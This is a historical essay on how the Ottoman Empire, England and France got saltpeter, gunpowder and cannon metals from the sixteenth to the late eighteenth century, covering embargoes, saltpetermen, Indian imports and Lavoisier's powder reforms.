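The Ottoman sultan who asked Aurangzeb to keep Indian saltpeter from the Christian states needed it much less than they did. His dynasty ruled Anatolia, the Balkans, Syria, Iraq and Egypt, and much of Hungary for about a century and a half. These lands had plenty of saltpeter, copper and wood. Sulfur was harder to find, and tin was harder still. The Ottomans made most of their own powder and cannon in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and they seem not to have depended on foreign powder until the war with Russia that began in 1768.

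### Saltpeter from villages and contractors

In *A török hadsereg lőporellátása a 16—17. századi magyarországi hadjáratokban*, a study of the army's powder supply in Hungary, Gábor Ágoston (1992) uses Ottoman accounts in the Istanbul archives to add many more saltpeter-making places to the about two dozen that an earlier historian had counted from travelers' reports and printed sources. A single powder works, at Bor in central Anatolia, took saltpeter from nine places.

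Some villages and towns supplied saltpeter in return for tax relief. Nagykőrös, a Hungarian market town, delivered between 1.5 and 3.4 tons a year to the mill at Buda from 1631 to 1660. In 1688–89 officials listed 790 households around Kyustendil, now in Bulgaria, that each owed about 25 kilograms to the works at Salonica. A nuniya family in Bihar could make at least ten times that much in a season, so the Kyustendil households were probably farmers who made saltpeter as a side duty. A few communities also made gunpowder. *First archival evidence of gunpowder production in Dimitsana*, on dimitsana.gr, describes a sixteenth-century register that lists Greek villagers who supplied powder to fortresses in the Peloponnese.

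For the more important sites, the treasury set aside the revenue of particular districts to buy saltpeter at a fixed price. Karaman, the province around Bor, usually produced about 119 tons a year under this system in the 1630s and 1640s. Before and during big campaigns, officials also made compulsory purchases at low prices. In 1558–59 the treasury at Buda usually paid 200 akçe (small silver coins) for a kantar of about 54 kilograms. Around 1570 Hungarian merchants were selling the same amount to the Ottomans for 600. Even at official prices, saltpeter was a large expense. In 1668–69, near the end of a long war with Venice over Crete, the government bought 416 tons this way for 10.2 million akçe, a little less than a month's pay for all 53,849 janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry.

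By the eighteenth century private investors were paying for much of the supply. Askin (2025), in *Saltpeter Contracts and Rival Contractors in the 18th-Century Niğde, 1696–1774*, finds that the state mill in Istanbul provided less than 20 percent of the capital for saltpeter around Niğde, near Bor, and wealthy contractors provided the rest. They bought nitrous earth from peasants for very little and advanced it, with cash, to local refiners, who signed debt contracts to sell the saltpeter back at a set price. The merchants of Patna had controlled their producers in much the same way.

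The government tried to stop saltpeter from leaving the empire. In 1568 it ordered officials at Belgrade to let only the treasury buy it, and to confiscate any they found in private hands. The Hungarians across the frontier did the same, and in 1596 their parliament made smuggling it out punishable by death.

Charcoal was easy to get, but sulfur often had to be brought from elsewhere. Bor received 39 tons of sulfur from Istanbul in 1673 and 1674, slightly more than the powder it made in those years contained. Later, Venice and Trieste shipped sulfur to Egypt and Syria.

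### How much powder the Ottomans made

Ágoston lists eleven main powder works, from Buda to Yemen, but considers the surviving figures too patchy to give a total for the empire in any one year. The table combines his figures with a French estimate for Egypt in 1798 and with figures for the capital from İstanbul Tarihi's *The Gunpowder Factories of Istanbul*, which takes some of its numbers from his later work.

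| Powder works | Period | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Late 1500s | 216 |
| Baghdad | 1575–76 | About 270 |
| Istanbul, two works | Early 1570s | About 305 |
| Bor | Mid-1600s | About 108 |
| Istanbul, two works | About 1688–98 | 169 |
| Istanbul, Bakırköy works | 1700s | 85 to 169 |
| Egypt | 1798 | 82 |

The figure of 305 tons assumes that two works in Istanbul kept up their monthly rate all year, which they may not have done. If they did, Egypt, Baghdad and Istanbul could together make nearly 800 tons a year in the 1570s, not counting Buda or anywhere else. That is more than Britain used in a typical year of the Seven Years' War, nearly two centuries later.

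Armies could still run short, because the powder was often in the wrong place. Buda had ten powder mills in 1567 and sometimes sent its surplus to Belgrade or Istanbul. But during the 1593–1606 war against the Habsburgs, commanders in Hungary kept asking for more. The government ordered 378 tons from Egypt in 1593, the same amount in 1595, 216 tons in 1599 and 270 tons in 1604. Some of these orders were well above Egypt's usual annual output, so officials must have expected to draw on stocks there. One minister, Hasan Pasha, warned the sultan that even 100,000 gold coins would be no use if nobody prepared the powder in time.

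Contemporaries disagreed about the quality of Ottoman powder. The Ottoman writer Kâtib Çelebi complained in the 1650s that Egyptian powder barely threw the shot and damaged the guns. Montecuccoli, a Habsburg general of the same period, thought Ottoman powder excellent and was amazed by how much of it the Ottomans wasted. Ágoston points out that both could be right, since quality varied between powder works. The works at Bor used 69 percent saltpeter in the 1670s and those in Istanbul used 75 percent in the 1690s, both well within the European range.

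In *Guns for the Sultan* (2005), Ágoston argues that the Ottoman Empire was self-sufficient in gunpowder. According to Ayduz's review of the book, Ágoston finds that production met the empire's needs until the mid-eighteenth century and that reforms restored self-sufficiency at the century's end. This must apply to the empire as a whole, since Ágoston's own evidence from Hungary shows that a single frontier could not always supply itself.

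*The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* presents the Ottomans as much weaker. In it, Frey calls their saltpeter output meager for the empire's size, says they bought much of their powder from the English and Dutch, and puts their own production in the later eighteenth century at 169 tons a year. He cites Ágoston's book for this figure and uses it in his world estimate.

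Frey's figure of 169 tons for the empire's powder output is probably too low. At the weight İstanbul Tarihi uses for the kantar, it equals 3,000 kantars, exactly the top of the range for the Bakırköy works alone. Salonica and Gallipoli also made powder until the 1790s, and Frey counts Egypt separately. It looks very much as though he mistook one factory's output for the whole empire's.

Output did fall. Egypt made less than half as much in 1798 as in the late 1500s, and Istanbul's main works never matched the rate of the 1570s. But part of this fall came long before the Ottomans were in trouble. Faroqhi (2018) argues in *Making Things to Serve Sultans, Viziers and Army Commanders (1450-1800)* that they supplied their armies with weapons and food better than the Russians did until about 1750. Eighteenth-century wars used far more powder than earlier ones, as Britain's consumption shows, so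 a state that only kept up its old output would have fallen behind.

### The shortage after 1768

Mahmud Raif, an Ottoman official and reformer of the 1790s whom İstanbul Tarihi quotes, recalled that after the Russian war began, the works at Istanbul, Salonica and Gallipoli produced powder that looked like mud and was good only for festivals. The government had to buy its battle powder abroad. Most of that was also unusable, and the government could not always get it when needed. According to Faroqhi, some came from as far away as Sweden.

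Mahmud Raif blamed the managers, who held their posts for a year at a time and used them to enrich themselves. The Bakırköy works paid wages for 366 workers, more than it ever employed. It also powered its machinery with horses, which cost more than water power and ground the ingredients less evenly. Fires and explosions damaged the works in 1707, 1725, 1765 and 1791, and after the 1725 fire it did not restart until 1727. Faroqhi puts more weight on money, finding that the state's wartime demands fell hardest on the most prosperous workshops and that a lack of working capital became a permanent problem after the war ended in 1774.

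A shortage of saltpeter seems a weaker explanation, although the loss of Hungary's rich deposits cannot have helped. The contractors at Niğde were competing fiercely for business in the same period, and in 1798 French observers found that Egypt was sending about 62 tons of saltpeter a year to Genoa and that it was very cheap in Cairo. Egypt was still an Ottoman province, although local lords largely ran it for themselves. The Ottomans had saltpeter, but they did not have enough good mills or enough control over their provinces to turn it into powder for the army.

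In 1793 the government put all the powder works under one ministry, with a senior official in charge. The following year it began a new water-powered works with European equipment at Azadlu, outside Istanbul. Mahmud Raif, who was promoting the reforms and had reason to exaggerate, claimed that Azadlu made 564 tons of powder a year, as good as English powder, and that the empire had begun to sell powder abroad. İstanbul Tarihi accepts that the quality improved, but finds that output never reached the desired amount and that Azadlu exported nothing. Faroqhi nonetheless agrees with Ágoston that the reforms made the empire self-sufficient again, which would mean that it met its needs with much less than 564 tons a year.

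Azadlu opened in 1796, twenty-two years after the end of the war that had exposed the problem. A country with its own saltpeter could therefore still need foreign powder for decades if its mills were bad. The empire still needed foreign equipment after the recovery. Azadlu installed new machinery from England in 1839, and the government bought five more English machines for Bakırköy during the Crimean War of the 1850s.

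### Copper from Anatolia, tin from abroad

Ottoman founders in the early sixteenth century cast cannon only in bronze, since cheaper iron guns came into use much later. Gun bronze is roughly nine parts copper to one part tin. In *The Activities of the State Cannon-Foundry (Tophane-i Amire) at Istanbul*, Heywood found from an account book that the sultan's main foundry received about 600 tons of metal between 1522 and 1526 and cast 1,027 guns and a few siege cannon from it. Most of the guns were fairly small, including 625 of about 170 kilograms each, but 32 weighed more than four tons.

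The Ottomans had plenty of copper, with particularly large deposits near Kastamonu in northern Anatolia. The palace stores sent the foundry about 267 tons of it in these years. Roughly half of all the metal was scrap, mostly burst or obsolete guns. The founders also melted down old pitch boilers, and bells and guns captured at Rhodes.

The foundry received only about 28 tons of new tin. Two fifths came from a government store, and the rest from Luigi Gritti, a Venetian businessman close to the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister. If tin made up a tenth of the bronze, Gritti supplied enough for about 370 of the foundry's large guns, which weighed just under half a ton each. The foundry cast 355 guns of that type in the period, so losing him as a supplier could have seriously damaged production.

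Tin was still hard to withhold. The foundry needed little of it, and 28 tons would fit in one ship. Founders could also recover tin by melting down old cannon. An embargo would have made it hard to enlarge the artillery, but the Ottomans could have kept recasting the guns they had.

### Papal and royal bans

Christian rulers had been trying to keep war materials from the Ottomans since the fourteenth century. According to Muslim Heritage, a history website, Pope Gregory XI issued a proclamation in 1373 banning the sale of goods including weapons, iron, copper, tin, sulfur and saltpeter. Several rulers passed laws to support the ban, and Spain, Austria, the papacy and the Knights of Malta tried to seize ships that broke it.

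Dubrovnik, a trading city on the Adriatic, banned arms exports to the eastern Mediterranean as early as 1301, but it became one of the main suppliers of guns and powder to the Balkans. In 1463 the Ottoman grand vizier, campaigning in Bosnia, asked the city for saltpeter and sulfur, and in 1498 Sultan Bayezid II asked it for tin and iron to make cannon. Bartolomeo de Giano, who lived in Constantinople in 1438, complained that Italian ships were bringing in huge amounts of steel. The merchants' excuse was that they sold it only to Jews and Greeks, who then sold it to the Turks.

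It is hard to tell how large this early trade was. No record of arms sales to the Ottomans has turned up in the Venetian or Genoese archives for the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and much of the evidence for the trade comes from the papal bans on it. Popes kept renewing these bans, probably because merchants were disobeying them.

The English trade is better documented. England had tin mines, a Protestant queen who did not answer to the pope, and a supply of bronze bells taken from churches during the Reformation. An English ship at Livorno in 1573 carried tin, lead and broken bells, and another in 1579 took 20,000 crowns' worth of tin to the eastern Mediterranean. Brotton's *This Orient Isle* reproduces a 1582 letter in which Bernardino de Mendoza, the Spanish ambassador in London, told his king that the Turks bought English tin and lead "almost for its weight in gold".

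Mendoza was hostile to the English and was surely exaggerating the price. But he shrewdly pointed out that the pope's threat to excommunicate anyone who sold such goods made the English supply doubly important to the Ottomans. The ban discouraged some Catholic sellers and left more of the business to England, which could ignore it. The sultan granted the English trading privileges in 1580 and charged them customs duty of 3 percent, while the French paid 5 percent. The bans probably made Ottoman cannon more expensive, but there is no sign that they stopped the foundry from casting them.

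### Foreign founders

The Ottomans also brought in foreign experts, and not only for the siege of Constantinople in 1453. Cossart (2024), in *Contractor states and globalization of the market for naval artillery technology (1500–1750)*, notes that German, French, Venetian, Genoese, Spanish and Sicilian technicians still worked at the Istanbul foundry in the 1540s. By then, however, most of its craftsmen were Muslims.

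The foundry could have depended on foreigners even if most of its workers were local, since a few foreign masters might have known things that the others did not. Heywood's account book lists the names of Ottoman superintendents in the 1520s but does not record where the workers came from. The Ottomans also sent their own gun experts to North Africa, Central Asia, India and Aceh, in Sumatra, to help allies and hold back the Portuguese. This is better evidence of self-sufficiency, because they could hardly have spared these men if they had still depended on hired Europeans for ordinary casting. That dependence probably lasted less than a century after 1453.

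Ottoman dependence on foreigners returned when the techniques changed. For much of the eighteenth century the Ottomans relied on skilled Europeans who happened to defect to them. In the 1780s, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, they began arranging formal missions with foreign governments, and French engineers and artisans supervised the making of artillery, shells and ships. This worked while the Ottomans could afford to copy the new weapons. After 1850 repeating rifles, machine guns and modern warships changed too quickly and cost too much to copy, and by the end of the century the army was buying its rifles from Mauser and its artillery from Krupp, both German firms.

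## England: from imported saltpeter to digging at home to Indian supply

In the early sixteenth century England depended on foreigners for gunpowder. Henry VIII's armies, forts and growing navy used far more saltpeter than the country produced. In 1515 he commissioned a German, Hans Wolf, to gather saltpeter wherever he could find it in England, but this made little difference. When Elizabeth I became queen in 1558, as much as 90 percent of England's saltpeter was imported, according to a summary of David Cressy's research in Reviews in History. Over the next century English governments tried new foreign sellers, then dug for saltpeter in their subjects' stables and dovecotes, and finally turned to India.

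In the mid-sixteenth century, England replaced much of its imported gunpowder with powder milled at home, but the mills still used foreign saltpeter, the most important ingredient. Morris (2000), in *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage and Gunpowder*, found that at least 42 percent of the powder the Ordnance Office bought between 1547 and 1553 was foreign. By 1559–61 the foreign share had fallen to 14 percent.

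### Antwerp and the Baltic

Before Elizabeth's reign, English merchants bought much of the government's powder and saltpeter at Antwerp and stored it there. According to *A History of Surrey* (1905), edited by H. E. Malden, they needed a licence from the local sovereign to ship it home, and by the end of Mary's reign that sovereign was the king of Spain. This was a problem for Elizabeth, a Protestant, because Spain became her most dangerous enemy.

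The Baltic was the main alternative. England was one of the chief buyers of Baltic powder in the later sixteenth century, and in the 1620s its merchants were still buying powder at Danzig, a Polish port that was also a major source of saltpeter. Wars there could disrupt the trade, as in 1626, when the king of Denmark's army took £161 worth of powder belonging to the English East India Company. In 1625 Lord Carew, the head of the Ordnance, proposed buying saltpeter from Germany and the Baltic, hoping there was some to spare because fighting had destroyed many of the mills that would have used it.

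Outright refusals seem to have been rare. An essay of 1600, endorsed by Elizabeth's minister Robert Cecil, says that in 1595 the Duke of Pomerania, on the Baltic coast, would not sell powder at any price because he did not want to weaken his own country. The essay looks like a bid for a contract to make powder in England, so its author had reason to play up the danger of relying on imports. Morris finds that the Ordnance Office bought foreign powder in both 1595 and 1596, so the duke's refusal may have caused delay and expense, but England still had other sellers.

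The English feared that other princes would cut off their supplies, and they did the same to Ireland. They banned powder sales to the Irish and threatened to execute anyone who made powder or saltpeter there. In 1625 Carew still wrote that earlier governments had been wise to keep the method from the Irish, although he now wanted to look for saltpeter in Ireland.

### A German method and Moroccan saltpeter

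In 1561 Elizabeth's government agreed to pay Gerrard Honricke, a German captain, £300 to write down how to make saltpeter and teach Englishmen to do it. Two London tradesmen received a ten-year licence to oversee the work. They promised to sell to the government at the Antwerp price or at a penny a pound below the English price. With a saving of a penny a pound, the government would recover its £300 after buying 72,000 pounds of saltpeter, which Morris thinks would have taken well under a year.

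She uses this bargain to argue that the government wanted cheap saltpeter at least as much as a secure supply. The documents do show officials constantly haggling over price, but the two aims are hard to separate, because a government always short of money could not have built up much of a reserve at high prices.

Honricke's instructions essentially describe a nitre bed, but the English never adopted nitre beds as the Germans had. The reason is not certain, but cost is a likely one. Someone had to pay for the earth, the shelter and a year or more of labor before a bed yielded anything, whereas the floor of an old stable had been accumulating nitrates for decades at its owner's expense.

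Meanwhile, English merchants had found saltpeter in Morocco. In 1572 a merchant's agent who had gone there to sell linen learned that the ruler, Abdullah al-Ghalib, had stocks of it but would exchange them only for cannonballs. Morocco also wanted guns, shipwrights and ship timber, according to AramcoWorld (2012). The popes had banned arms sales to Morocco, and Portugal objected to them. In 1577 Elizabeth agreed to stop her merchants from selling arms there. That same year her ambassador, Edmund Hogan, obtained a load of Moroccan saltpeter.

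Morris puts Hogan's load at 90,000 pounds. But she converts it from quintals at 300 pounds each, about three times the usual weight, so the true figure was probably nearer 30,000.

The Earl of Leicester, Elizabeth's favorite, later took up the trade. He and three partners held a licence from the Moroccan ruler to exchange metals for saltpeter, which cost them £4,000 worth of metal. Their saltpeter imports were as follows:

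| Year of the partnership | Saltpeter imported (pounds) | Result on the saltpeter |
|---|---|---|
| 1585–86 | None | – |
| 1586–87 | 11,536 | Loss |
| 1587–88 | 14,280 | Loss |
| 1588–89 | 117,080 | Profit |

The last shipment was nearly twice the 65,236 pounds that England's own saltpeter makers delivered in 1589, so Morocco could make a difference in a good year, but it was not dependable. The partners lost money on most of their other imports and finished with 2 shillings and 8 pence more than the £5,000 they had put in. In 1590 the Moroccan ruler stopped saltpeter exports because he needed it himself. Nobody knows how long the ban lasted, though English merchants were buying saltpeter there again by the 1630s.

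### The saltpetermen

The government's main answer was to license men to dig for saltpeter. These saltpetermen worked in districts of one or more counties, and each district had a weekly quota, which in 1630 ranged from one to ten hundredweight. They could enter dovecotes, barns, stables, outhouses and the empty parts of cellars to take the earth, which was rich in dung and urine, but they could not dig in the other rooms of an inhabited house. The rules also required them to level the ground afterwards, rebuild anything they had pulled down and leave the place alone for some years, usually four.

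Pigeon droppings made dovecotes especially valuable sources of saltpeter. A group of powder-makers bidding for a contract in 1604 called dovecotes "the chiefest nurses of saltpetre". The group offered to limit digging to half an hour a day to avoid disturbing the birds, and to pay for any pigeons or eggs lost. Owners could not pave or board over a dovecote or stable floor, because that would stop new saltpeter from forming. Their neighborhoods had to provide carts at a fixed rate per mile.

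This system worked fairly well at first. By the end of Elizabeth's reign in 1603, it supplied up to half of the country's annual needs. The government gave a group led by the Evelyn family a monopoly on powder-making in 1588, the year the fleet facing the Spanish Armada ran short of powder. From 1600 to 1602 the Evelyns delivered 240,000 pounds of powder a year at sevenpence a pound, a penny less than before. They had so much left over in 1602 that 72,000 pounds went to the Dutch.

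England had almost stopped buying foreign powder by then, but it still needed foreign saltpeter. The surplus of 1602 is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a bigger war. James I made peace with Spain in 1604 and began to sell off his stocks. As the need for saltpeter fell, people lost patience with the men who dug for it, and in 1606 a legal challenge forced the saltpetermen to make concessions. Demand for powder rose again after the Thirty Years War began in 1618.

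### Charles I's target

Reviews in History reports that Charles I struggled in the 1630s to reach a target of 288 tons of saltpeter a year, but that figure may have been for gunpowder. From 1625 the king's contracts called for 576,000 pounds of powder a year, which is 288 tons if a ton is 2,000 pounds, as it was when merchants counted saltpeter in hundredweights of 100 pounds. Powder that was three quarters saltpeter would have needed 216 tons of it, close to the saltpetermen's 1637 quota of 433,200 pounds, or just under 217 tons.

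The saltpetermen usually missed even this lower figure. Morris estimates that they delivered about 313,200 pounds a year between 1623 and 1637, which is the quota minus the shortfall that the powder-maker John Evelyn complained of. That estimate is probably too high. The Evelyns' recorded deliveries and sales from 1623 to 1636 come to about 4.35 million pounds of powder, which would have required only about 233,000 pounds of saltpeter a year, ignoring waste. By these two estimates, the saltpetermen met between a little over half and nearly three quarters of their quota.

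The saltpetermen did better in the late 1630s. Merchants imported about 28 percent of the saltpeter that reached the king's store between May and November 1637, so the saltpetermen must have supplied the other 72 percent. New powder-makers delivered the full 576,000 pounds that year and again in 1639. England could therefore meet its target, but it still needed imports.

Lack of money caused some of the earlier shortage. The government fell behind in paying the Evelyns, who then could not pay the saltpetermen, and in 1625 John Evelyn refused to deliver any more powder. In 1628 the government bought Dutch powder instead. An official, John Heydon, complained that it was worse and cost twice as much. He said the king would have had more and better powder if he had paid the Evelyns.

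The official price of saltpeter made matters worse. The powder-maker paid 63 shillings and 4 pence a hundredweight. A statement of 1636 put the cost of making it in England at 75 shillings, while Moroccan saltpeter cost only 45. If the 75 shillings is right, a saltpeterman who dealt honestly lost money on every hundredweight. Saltpetermen could make up the loss by underpaying for carts or by taking money from owners who wanted them to dig somewhere else, and both practices seem to have been common. The men of Kingston in Surrey complained that the saltpetermen paid them for a seven-mile journey when the real distance was eighteen.

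### Digging and the quarrel with Parliament

Sir Francis Seymour wrote in 1630 that the saltpetermen "care not in whose house they digge" and that they broke in if anyone resisted. In Oxfordshire, Nicholas Stephens let his men dig up churches to meet his quota. In Wiltshire, the rector of Knoyle, father of the architect Christopher Wren, had a pigeon house with stone walls twenty feet high. The first dig shook it so badly that he had to prop up one side, and the north wall fell in after a second dig in 1637. The rector held office in the Order of the Garter, so he could take his case directly to the king, which few other victims could do.

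Charles did look for a less hated method. In 1627 he gave a patent to two men who said they could make saltpeter without carts or digging in houses, and he ordered his subjects to save their own urine all year round, along with as much of their animals' as they could. Nothing seems to have come of it. He was also willing to hear complaints and sometimes jailed saltpetermen who went too far. But Morris points out that he would not change the terms of their licences, because that would have made powder more expensive.

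Charles also used his control of powder to raise money. From 1635 all legal powder had to pass through the royal stores. In 1637 he banned imports of powder and raised the price to 18 pence a pound, although it cost him only seven and a half. Landowners thus put up with digging that supplied the king with cheap powder, but had to pay the high price themselves. So did merchants, and in the 1641 act that ended the monopoly, Parliament blamed that price for the loss of ships to pirates and the enslavement of their crews.

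Later that year Parliament listed its complaints against the king's government in the Grand Remonstrance, among them "vexation and oppression" by the saltpetermen. *A History of Surrey* notes that no statute before 1641 had mentioned the making of saltpeter. The right to enter a subject's property and dig it up rested entirely on the king's authority, and much of the wider constitutional quarrel was about that authority.

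The Remonstrance had about two hundred clauses, and religion and taxation surely did more than saltpeter to bring about the war. Once the fighting started, Parliament itself went back to digging, because it needed saltpeter as badly as the king had and no one had found a better way to get it at home. By October 1643 its agents had the power to search pigeon houses, stables and outbuildings between sunrise and sunset.

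### Powder in the civil war

When the war began in 1642, Parliament controlled the Tower of London, which held the main stores, and the powder mills in London, Portsmouth and Hull. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the mills at Chilworth in Surrey, which the East India Company had set up in the 1620s, also supplied Parliament, except during Royalist raids.

Oxford had no powder works ready when Charles moved there, so he turned to the unlicensed makers his officials had spent years trying to suppress. One of them was William Baber, from a Bristol family that had been making illegal powder for decades. He delivered nearly 150 barrels at Oxford in the first half of 1643. At 100 pounds a barrel, that was about 15,000 pounds of powder, far less than the 576,000 pounds a year that the king's contractors had supplied before the war. The Oxford works never met more than a fraction of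 the Royalists' needs. A quarter of a century later, Baber was still asking for his money. He told Charles II in a petition, published as *1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder*, that his creditors tormented him daily.

According to *Reviews in History*, the shortage probably helped to defeat the king. That seems reasonable, though it is hard to say how much, since Parliament also had the navy and the wealth of London. Losing the mills did not stop the Royalists, who fought for four years on imported powder and whatever they could make, but it made them depend on foreign sellers and on keeping ports open, while Parliament could also make powder close to its main stores.

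### The change to Indian saltpeter

The East India Company's first saltpeter cargoes were small. *Reviews in History* dates them to the reign of James I, who died in 1625, and the Environment & Society Portal to 1626. The government soon put pressure on the Company in a way it could not have done with a foreign ruler such as the Duke of Pomerania. In 1636 it offered £3 a hundredweight for saltpeter, and when the Company refused, it threatened to charge for permission to export the silver the Company needed to trade in Asia. The Company gave in.

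The state's powder-makers were using Indian saltpeter well before the monarchy returned in 1660. Keith Fairclough, in the Gunpowder & Explosives History Group's *Newsletter 2* (2001), describes a December 1649 contract under which the London merchant William Pennoyer supplied the Ordnance with powder made from the Company's saltpeter. In several years of Charles II's reign (1660–1685), Indian imports exceeded 1,000 tons, more than three times his father's target. This supply allowed the government to stop sending men to dig for saltpeter in people's stables.

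Bihar's great advantage was quantity. The earth in English stables and dovecotes could yield only a limited amount before it needed years to recover, and the harder the saltpetermen worked it, the angrier the owners became. Price explains the change less well. In the late 1630s the Company sold its saltpeter for 60 to 80 shillings a hundredweight, which was not clearly cheaper than the 75 shillings it supposedly cost to make saltpeter in England.

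England still depended on imports, though through a different supply line. Before 1757 its ships could escort saltpeter across the ocean, but they could not make the Mughals sell it or stop the Dutch from buying more. The Company imported very little in 1691 and 1692, just after it had lost a war with the Mughals and while England was at war with France.

The 1693 pamphlet *Reasons Humbly Offered*, quoted by Jha, said of saltpeter that "we can neither Fight nor Trade, or send a Ship to Sea, without it". It advised buying from England's enemies if there was no other source, especially in wartime. This was odd advice, even in an argument for more imports, because England had spent much of the previous century trying not to need foreign rulers' permission to get saltpeter. It was also sensible, because England could get the means to keep fighting an enemy by paying that enemy for saltpeter.

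The new arrangement had advantages over the old one. The supplier was an English company that Parliament and the king could regulate, and its ships did not have to pass through Danish waters or wait for a Spanish licence. In years of large imports the government could build up reserves to draw on if a fleet was late. But supply remained at risk in India until the Company took control of Bihar after Plassey, which gave Britain control of the source as well as the sea route.

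## France: replacing saltpeter it could no longer import

France lost its supply of Indian saltpeter when the British took over Bengal in the middle of the Seven Years' War, and lost it again in later wars with Britain. The first time, it relied on saltpeter collected at home and ran short of powder. By the 1790s, its state powder service had spent nearly twenty years learning to extract more saltpeter from French soil.

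### Powder in the Seven Years' War

From 1665 the French crown leased its monopoly on powder and saltpeter to private financiers, known as the Ferme des Poudres. Their workers scraped nitrous earth and plaster from stables, cellars and sometimes living quarters, and were about as unpopular as the English saltpetermen. The Ferme also imported saltpeter from India and Egypt at a good profit. The historian Patrice Bret finds in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres* (1994) that the Ferme made a fortune from hunting powder and powder for export, while the artillery and the navy went short of powder.

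According to James Frey's *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain*, France was cut off from India during the war and collected 761 tons of saltpeter, apparently in a year, at a cost of 600,000 livres. It made about 725 tons of powder, roughly half of what it thought it needed. Powder that was three quarters saltpeter would have required only 544 tons of it. The difference would make sense if the 761 tons was crude saltpeter, which lost more than a quarter of its weight in refining. If it was already refined, something other than the saltpeter supply limited powder production.

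A shortage of saltpeter was probably not the main cause of France's defeat. The French blamed it, according to Reviews in History, and Bret counts the poor supply of powder among the causes, but Britain won the war on about 657 tons of powder a year, less than France made. The comparison is rough, because the British figure covers only government powder, the French one may include powder for hunters and merchants, and France had larger armies to supply. Even so, it makes saltpeter alone an unlikely explanation for the defeat. Blaming saltpeter was also convenient, since it excused the generals and gave reformers a case against the Ferme.

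### Turgot's powder service

In 1775 Turgot, the reforming finance minister, took the monopoly back from the financiers. On 1 July a state service, the Régie des Poudres et Salpêtres, replaced the Ferme. One of its four directors was the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who stayed until 1792. Lavoisier credited the idea for the reform to a colleague, Le Faucheux, who had worked in the old administration, but Lavoisier's standing with Turgot and at the Academy of Sciences made him the central figure.

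Lavoisier began by finding out what people already knew. The directors sent their district officials thirty-three questions, and the twenty replies that survive fill about 350 pages. He inquired about nitre beds abroad and, with Turgot's agreement, sent a former officer of the French India company to study how saltpeter formed in India. When the academy at Besançon sent him a set of essays on making saltpeter, he complained that they contained more opinions than experiments.

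In August 1775 the Academy of Sciences announced a prize for research on saltpeter, to be awarded in 1778. To guide the entrants, the Régie published a survey of earlier work of more than 600 pages, *Recueil de memoires et d'observation sur la formation*. The entries were still too weak, so the Academy put off the award until 1782. The winners were the Thouvenel brothers, one a doctor and the other the Régie's commissioner at Nancy. Lavoisier could not compete because he was a member of the Academy, and he had already been a director for seven years by 1782, though Frey names him as the winner and says that the prize earned him his post.

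The Régie also changed who ran the works. Under the Ferme, local lawyers and merchants had usually got these posts through connections. From 1783 recruits had to pass an examination and then train for two to four years. Bret (1995), in *La enseñanza durante la revolución química en el Arsenal*, describes a course that began with mathematics, physics and chemistry at the Paris Arsenal, under a teacher Lavoisier had chosen, and continued with practical work in a refinery, a powder mill and the accounts office. One pupil, Eleuthère Irénée du Pont, later founded the largest powder mill in the Americas. Mauskopf (1995), in *Lavoisier and the improvement of gunpowder production*, argues that Lavoisier's science improved French powder mainly through this training.

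### Potash and nitre beds

In the late 1770s, nitre beds were France's main hope for producing more saltpeter. The Régie published instructions in 1777 for building them on the Swedish model, and noblemen, chemists and even villages took up the idea. In the long run the beds did little for French supply, and Bret calls them only a relative success. Robert Multhauf's *The French Crash Program for Saltpeter Production* (1971) is the most detailed study of the effort. Mauskopf describes its subject as Lavoisier's unsuccessful attempt to develop artificial saltpeter.

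Potash, the potassium carbonate in wood ash, worked much better. Old plaster and cellar walls are full of calcium, so much of what French workers collected was calcium nitrate, and those who used too little potash to convert it all to saltpeter lost the rest. The Régie published guides to making potash and to treating the liquid left after the saltpeter crystallized, and it sent inspectors around the roughly 800 workshops that supplied its refineries. In Touraine, Anjou and Poitou, where the earth was naturally rich in saltpeter, one official doubled output in four years by spreading the use of potash.

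| Year | French saltpeter output (tons) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 832 | Reviews in History |
| 1776 | 881 | Frey |
| 1784 | 1,273 | Both |
| 1788 | 1,812 | Frey |

The first two figures are for different years, so they do not conflict. In French pounds of 489.5 grams they come to almost exactly 1.7 and 1.8 million, and the 1784 figure comes to 2.6 million, so all three probably go back to official accounts in round numbers. The 1788 figure is a round 4 million only in English pounds, which are lighter. Frey probably used the wrong pound, in which case output that year was about 1,958 tons. (His 725 tons of powder in the Seven Years' War seems to have the same fault, and should perhaps be 783.)

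Either way, output slightly more than doubled between 1776 and 1788, which fits Bret's statement that it doubled in twelve years. By the time Lavoisier died, he was reputed to have quintupled it, which is far too generous. Frey also says that making its own saltpeter had saved France £21 million. Even if France had made 1,812 tons every year from 1776 to 1788, the saving would be about £890 a ton, more than nine times what the English company charged for saltpeter in 1693. Frey may have meant livres, which were worth about a twenty-fourth as much as pounds.

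In 1788, even after supplying the American rebels, France had 2,265 tons of powder in store, enough to last its forces about two years. It still imported several shiploads of Indian saltpeter a year, mainly for its best artillery powder.

In 1788 the Régie even tested powder that replaced saltpeter with potassium chlorate, another salt that gives off oxygen. An explosion at the Essonnes works, south of Paris, ended the tests. Le Roux (2017) reports in *The Grenelle Gunpowder Factory Explosion* that it killed three workers and that Lavoisier narrowly escaped.

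### The saltpeter campaign of 1793–94

The wars that followed the French Revolution cut France off from India again, and this time it lost its other suppliers too. When French troops overran the Dutch Republic in 1795, Britain seized the Dutch trading posts in India, and in 1801 it occupied the Danish ones.

On 4 December 1793 the National Convention, the revolutionary parliament, called on the whole population to collect saltpeter. The proposal came from the Committee of Public Safety, which was running the war. In *Rapport, présenté par Prieur (de la Côte-d'Or)*, the committee's spokesman, Prieur, predicted a harvest of 30 to 40 million pounds (about 14,700 to 19,600 tons), at least seven times what France had made in 1788.

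The decree invited people to leach the earth from their own cellars, stables and barns, and offered them 24 sous a pound for the saltpeter. Every commune received a short set of instructions and had to have them read aloud under the liberty tree on three successive rest days. People who could not do the work themselves could take their earth to a communal workshop, and each district had a paid agent to advise them. Places already covered by the regular saltpeter makers were exempt. Prieur backed the invitation with a threat, telling the Convention that anyone who knowingly held back useful material, even out of indifference, belonged with the counter-revolutionaries, and that local militants would make sure their cellars were dug.

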